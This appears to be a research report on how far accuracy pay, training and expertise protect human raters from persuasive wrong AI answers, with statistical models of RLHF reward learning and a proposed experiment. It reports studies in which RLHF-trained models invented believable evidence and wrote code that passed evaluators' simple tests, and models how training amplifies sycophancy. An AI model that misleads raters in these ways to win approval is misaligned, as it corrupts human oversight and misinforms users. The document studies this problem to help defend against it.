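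*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had crowd workers and experts rate 21 aspects of empathy in written conversations. The median agreement between the two groups was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. Such leniency lowers the agreement score without affecting choices between two responses, so the study does not show how often the two groups would choose differently.

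*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with the human coders of 14 research papers, using 20 texts from each. On a similar scale, agreement with the original coders averaged 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for language models. The models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. These scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, since the coders could have been wrong.

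Both studies suggest that results from crowd workers may not apply to trained coders or experts. But neither varied how persuasive a text was, so they do not show that experts are harder to mislead. A direct test would repeat Hosking and colleagues' experiment with working raters and experts, using questions that other people had already settled.

### Experience and deadlines

Professional raters have some advantages over survey participants. They do the same kind of task for weeks or months, and a contract worth thousands of dollars gives them more reason to be careful than a 75-pence prize. Some projects also select raters strictly. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2% of applicants, according to Bianet, and Outlier's *Frequently asked questions* describes a selective screening process and a degree requirement for some projects.

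Selection protects ratings only if it picks people who can find the relevant errors. Mercor's applicants have a video interview with an AI that assesses their technical depth but also, according to Bianet, their pace and enunciation. A degree in law helps a rater find a false claim about contracts, but not one about drug doses. A good reputation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems if past reviewers could not detect persuasive errors. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers with perfect records still trusted assertive text too much.

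Poor conditions can cancel these advantages. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their problems. After three months, a British trainer interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* had done 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. When training is unpaid, workers have a reason to study the instructions quickly.

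These accounts may overstate how common such problems are, because people with complaints are more likely to speak to a union or a reporter. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors, and 17 of the 19 who replied thought the pay was fair and only six found the work repetitive. The survey was voluntary and came from the researchers who had hired them.

We found no study that measured how fatigue or a quota changes the effect of a persuasive answer on working raters. A deadline should do the most harm when raters could have checked the answer with more time. A pharmacist with half an hour can look up a suspicious dose, but with only three minutes she may have to rely on how confident the answer sounds, much as an untrained person would.

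## How much persuasion would remain in professional rating

A developer needs two numbers to predict how far a persuasive wrong answer would move professional raters. The first is the persuasion effect among people paid a flat fee, which many experiments measure. The second is the remaining share, which is the effect with accuracy pay or training divided by the effect without it. A brief search found no measurement of this share among working raters, so an estimate for them has to come from crowd workers on similar tasks.

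### An estimate from the fact-checking experiment

The bonus experiment by Jain and colleagues is the closest match to rating work, because people judged real AI output and could search the web. The AI fact-checker was wrong about roughly 111 of the 280 difficult sentences, and for those its evidence, reasoning and verdict supported the wrong rating.

The researchers measured the effect in log-odds. If *p* is the probability of a correct rating, the log-odds are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], so 50% correct is 0 and 73% correct is about 1.

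| Raters | Change in log-odds of a correct rating when they saw the AI's case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −0.768 | 0.174 |
| Bonus for 80% accuracy | −1.108 | 0.184 |

The remaining share is 1.108/0.768, or about 1.4. Taken at face value, this means the wrong verdict did 44% more harm to raters who could earn the bonus than to those who could not.

The difference between the two effects is 0.34. If the estimates are independent, its standard error is √(0.174² + 0.184²), or about 0.25, which gives a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.84. The interval includes zero, so the bonus may have had no effect. On the same assumptions, the remaining share could be between about 0.8 and 2.8, a range that includes a small reduction in harm but not a halving.

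Most of the uncertainty comes from the raters who worked alone. The bonus raised their log-odds of a correct rating by 0.342, almost exactly the difference between the two effects. Raters who saw the wrong verdict did about equally badly with and without the bonus, so it did not protect them. The remaining share was about 1.4 if the unaided raters' gain was real, but about 1 if it was luck, which is possible because the gain was barely significant.

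This evidence comes from a single task, done by groups of crowd workers a week apart. The AI's errors were not meant to mislead, and an on-screen warning told raters that its verdict could be wrong. Responses trained to win approval might mislead people in other ways, and taking extra care might help raters more, or less, than it did here.

### Other experiments give different shares

Two other sets of experiments varied accuracy pay while an AI gave wrong advice. Their remaining shares depend on the scale of measurement:

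| Experiment | What some participants received | Remaining share in percentage points | Remaining share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film questions, Study 2 | pay | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Film questions, Study 3 | pay | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Film questions, Study 4 | pay | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning problems (Shaw and Nave) | pay and feedback | 1.60 | 1.51 |

All the figures are based on the share of correct answers. In the film studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, pay looks more protective when measured in log-odds, because people with the AI gave so few correct answers that a gain of a few percentage points was proportionally large. Log-odds are the better scale for predicting what happens in training, because the gap between two scores in a Bradley–Terry reward model is itself a log-odds. A remaining share of 0.5 on this scale therefore means that persuasion moves the learned scores half as far.

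Rating work includes both obscure facts, like the film trivia, and problems that careful thought helps solve. Estimates of the share of a persuasion effect that remains when people are paid for accuracy range from about 0.5 to 1.5, and none come from professional raters. A developer therefore has little reason to discount a persuasion effect because raters are paid for accuracy. A remaining share of 1 is a sensible planning assumption, and 0.5 is an optimistic one.

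There is even less evidence on training. The feedback experiments gave shares from about 0.4 to 1.8, depending on the adviser's record, and none of them taught people to judge the answers.

### Why a missing interaction is weak evidence

Several experiments that paid bonuses for accuracy found no significant change in how much people followed an AI. Statisticians call such a change an interaction, and experiments of ordinary size usually miss it. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why with a short calculation.

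Take an experiment with *N* people in four equal groups, with and without a persuasive message and with and without accuracy pay. SD is the standard deviation of the judgments within each group. The average persuasion effect compares half the people with the other half, so its standard error is

√(SD²/(*N*/2) + SD²/(*N*/2)) = 2 × SD/√*N*

The interaction compares two differences, each between groups of only *N*/4 people. Its standard error is

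√(4 × SD²/(*N*/4)) = 4 × SD/√*N*

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error. If it is also half as large as the average effect, the ratio of its size to its standard error is only a quarter as large. That ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, so matching the average effect's ratio takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

If the message shifts judgments by 25 points under a flat fee and by 15 under accuracy pay, the interaction (10 points) is half the average effect (20 points), and the remaining share is 15/25, or 0.6. For any remaining share *r*, the required multiple is [(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]².

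| Remaining share | Sample needed, as a multiple of that for the average effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 16 |
| 0.75 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 361 |

Complete protection from persuasion is as easy to detect as persuasion's average effect, but the number of people needed rises quickly as protection becomes weaker. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes for medical trials. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 people, and detecting one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

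A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. The few such studies that reach significance overestimate the interaction more than threefold on average. Surprisingly strong protection against persuasion in a small experiment therefore deserves as much suspicion as a null result.

With a standard error of 0.25, the fact-checking experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a change in log-odds only if the change was about 0.7 or larger. That is more than 90% of the effect without a bonus, so the bonus would have had to remove nearly all the harm to be detected reliably. The interval around the estimate is more informative than the lack of significance. It is evidence against a large reduction in harm because the estimate was of an increase. With the same margin of error, an estimate near zero would not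 have been evidence against a large reduction.

A related mistake is to infer an interaction because one effect is significant and the other is not, which Data Colada, a blog on research methods, notes is common. In the fact-checking study, showing raters only the AI's evidence raised the log-odds of a correct rating by 0.308 without a bonus (p = 0.023) and by 0.130 with one (p = 0.348). The researchers concluded that the bonus had reduced the benefit of the AI's help. But the difference between the two effects is 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.19, so it could easily be due to chance.

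### How a smaller effect can still train a model the wrong way

Even if accuracy pay halved the effect of persuasion, that might not be enough to protect a trained model. Split the score of each response in the Bradley–Terry formula into two parts, its quality *q* and its persuasiveness *s*, meaning whatever makes it convincing apart from its quality. The weight *b* is how much persuasiveness counts for raters compared with quality. Then

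P(A preferred) = σ[(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + *b*(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)]

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Suppose answer A is one unit better in quality than answer B, so that 73% of raters prefer A when the two are equally persuasive. If *b* is the weight raters give to persuasiveness relative to quality, B wins most comparisons once *b* times its advantage in persuasiveness exceeds 1. B therefore needs an advantage of more than 2 units if *b* is 0.5, and more than 4 if accuracy pay or training has halved *b* to 0.25.

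| Persuasive advantage of the worse answer | Raters who prefer the better answer, *b* = 0.5 (%) | Raters who prefer the better answer, *b* = 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 73 |
| 1 | 62 | 68 |
| 2 | 50 | 62 |
| 3 | 38 | 56 |
| 4 | 27 | 50 |
| 5 | 18 | 44 |

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not *b*. When *b* is 0.5 and the worse answer has an advantage of 3, the true gap between the scores is −0.5. The margin of error for that gap is about 0.4 with 100 ratings and about 0.04 with 10,000, so the extra ratings make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

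Training then magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies the original probability of each response by e<sup>β*r*</sup>, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the learned score and β is how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but its main theorem covers any behaviour. A behaviour becomes more common if the responses that contain it tend to have higher values of e<sup>β*r*</sup>.

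These figures are invented. They come from applying the formula to a model that, before training, gives the persuasive wrong answer 10% of the time and the plain correct answer the other 90%.

| *b* | Persuasive advantage of the wrong answer | Its lead in learned score | Its frequency after training, β = 4 (%) | Its frequency after training, β = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 | 45 | 94 |
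| 0.25 | 3 | −0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | +0.25 | 23 | 58 |

At an advantage of 3, halving *b* reverses the direction of training, and the wrong answer almost disappears. At an advantage of 5, halving *b* only slows the shift toward the wrong answer, which still becomes several times as common under strong training. The outcome depends mostly on whether protection brings the wrong answer's lead below zero.

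This concern applies even without deliberate manipulation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also assumes that a reward model can absorb raters' biases and that training can amplify them. It cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred, so *b* was above zero for at least that kind of appeal.

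### Raters who value quality more or can check it

Raters can also resist persuasion by giving more weight to quality. If quality has weight *a* instead of 1, the worse answer needs a persuasive advantage greater than *a*/*b* to overcome a quality gap of 1. With *b* at 0.5, raising *a* from 1 to 1.5 raises this threshold from 2 to 3. But a bonus that raised both weights by half would make raters more consistent without making them harder to mislead, because the threshold would stay at 2.

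The fact-checking results are roughly what less random guessing would produce. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the log-odds of a correct unaided rating by about half, from 0.46 to 0.71, and the harm from the AI's arguments for the wrong rating grew by a similar proportion. Both figures are too uncertain to prove that the bonus reduced guessing, but a reduction would explain how the remaining share could exceed 1 without the bonus making anyone more gullible.

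Checking the answer can do more than either weight. If a share *c* of raters check well enough to be certain of the better answer and the rest judge as before, the proportion who prefer it is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × σ[(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) + *b*(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)]

When *b* is 0.5 and the worse answer has an advantage of 3 in persuasiveness, 38% of the raters who don't check choose the better answer. The better answer then wins a majority if about one rater in five checks. If more than half of all raters check reliably, the better answer wins no matter how persuasive the other one is.

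### How persuasive wrong answers can get

The threshold matters only if a model can produce answers persuasive enough to cross it. The units of *s* are arbitrary, but *b* times the persuasive advantage is a shift in log-odds, and several experiments measured such shifts.

In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where everyone could win a prize for accuracy, wrong arguments lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.65 for Claude and 0.80 for DeepSeek. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's wrong case lowered them by 0.77 and 1.11. A drop of 0.65 makes most people answer wrongly if fewer than about 66% would otherwise have answered correctly. For a drop of 1.11, that threshold is about 75%.

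Most quiz takers still answered correctly on average, because they had started from 70% accuracy or more. The fact-checkers had started from 61%, and most of them went wrong. Persuasion of this strength is therefore unlikely to mislead most raters on easy comparisons, but it can on hard ones. Many real comparisons may be hard, since even the researchers on OpenAI's summary project agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a sample. If paying for accuracy reduced the effect of persuasion to 0.6 of its original size, most raters would go wrong only on comparisons that fewer than about 60 to 66% of them would have judged correctly without persuasion.

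Wen and colleagues studied evaluators who were selected, trained and paid for accuracy. They hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, as well as ten students of computing or electronic engineering. The evaluators first practised on warm-up examples. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For judging a program, they earned $1 to $9, depending on correctness and confidence.

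These are the percentages of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0 | 65.1 | 0.99 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 | 0.99 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 47.9 | 0.78 |

The shifts are about as large as those in the other experiments. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. On the programming task, its code was harder to read and often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators put at least as much effort into these programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 before RLHF.

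Besides the faults in the reading task, the critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports that the training setup cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, or short pieces of text. That limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to follow. Ordinary RLHF might therefore produce much less misleading output. But the evaluators did approve more of the wrong answers, whatever caused those answers.

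For the reading questions, the evaluators also had only three minutes to check answers against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people well over ten minutes to read. The programming result is more worrying, since evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, but it is based on ten students.

There are two reasons to expect less persuasion from a well-designed system. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that a model trained with the full story has little to gain from misleading people, because truthfulness is rewarded so highly. In the analysis of sycophancy, the drift also nearly disappears if the untrained model almost never gives the bad answer. Both reasons are weaker for questions beyond a model's ability, where truthfulness is harder to improve than presentation. Models can probably also become more persuasive, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested changed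 more minds than elite debaters who could earn up to £15 a conversation for matching it.

### A decisive experiment

An experiment to measure how much of persuasion's effect remains in professional rating would need to study working raters doing their usual tasks under their usual deadlines. It would also have to assign persuasive wording, accuracy pay and training randomly and independently. Each of these three can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations.

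The raters would compare pairs of responses for which independent experts, working without time pressure, had already decided which response was better. Each worse response would have a plain version and a persuasive one, with the same error and about the same length. In other pairs, the better response would be the persuasive one, because raters could otherwise learn that polished answers are wrong. The researchers would mix the test pairs into ordinary work so that the raters didn't know which pairs were tests.

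To test the effect of pay, one group of raters would earn a bonus for each test pair they judged correctly, and another would receive the same average amount whatever they answered, so that only the link to accuracy differed. The training would teach raters to find and verify the central claim and give them feedback on persuasive errors. A control course of equal length could cover the rating software. The test pairs would use topics left out of the training, and raters would judge some of them weeks later.

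Letting each rater see both kinds of wording makes the experiment affordable. Suppose persuasion lowers accuracy by 15 points under a flat fee and 9 points under accuracy pay, and about 60% of ratings are correct. With one test pair per rater, an 80% chance of detecting that 6-point difference would take about 8,400 raters. About 170 would be enough if each judged 50 plain and 50 persuasive pairs, and susceptibility varied between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points. At ten minutes a pair, with one test pair in every five, each rater would need about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The same raters could show whether training reduces the effect of persuasion, but testing whether training changes the effect of pay would take many more.

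The researchers could also train a reward model on each group's ratings and check whether it scored the persuasive wrong answers above the correct ones. Models trained on groups with different error rates might rank the answers the same way, or a small difference in errors might reverse the ranking.

A brief search found no study from 2026 that combines these features. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores, in which the researchers had planted errors of at least two points. All the raters received the same instructions, which told them to "verify, don't copy", and the experiment left out errors that required knowledge from outside the video to detect.

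The fourth experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* compared human and AI persuaders in 263 trials with people from Prolific. Everyone they tried to persuade received feedback, so the experiment cannot show what effect feedback had. The film studies varied pay but not how persuasively the AI presented its advice.

An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues had the right structure, with three factors assigned independently to 2,784 people. But the factors were a bonus, the quality of the first few AI suggestions, and whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged. People who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. A decisive experiment should therefore make rejecting a persuasive answer no more work than accepting it. Otherwise, the effect of the extra work could be mistaken for persuasion.

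The human evaluation by Wen and colleagues was also close to the required design. The researchers trained their evaluators, paid them for accuracy, and had them judge more and less misleading answers to the same kinds of question. If they had instead paid half of the evaluators a flat hourly wage, they could have calculated a remaining share.
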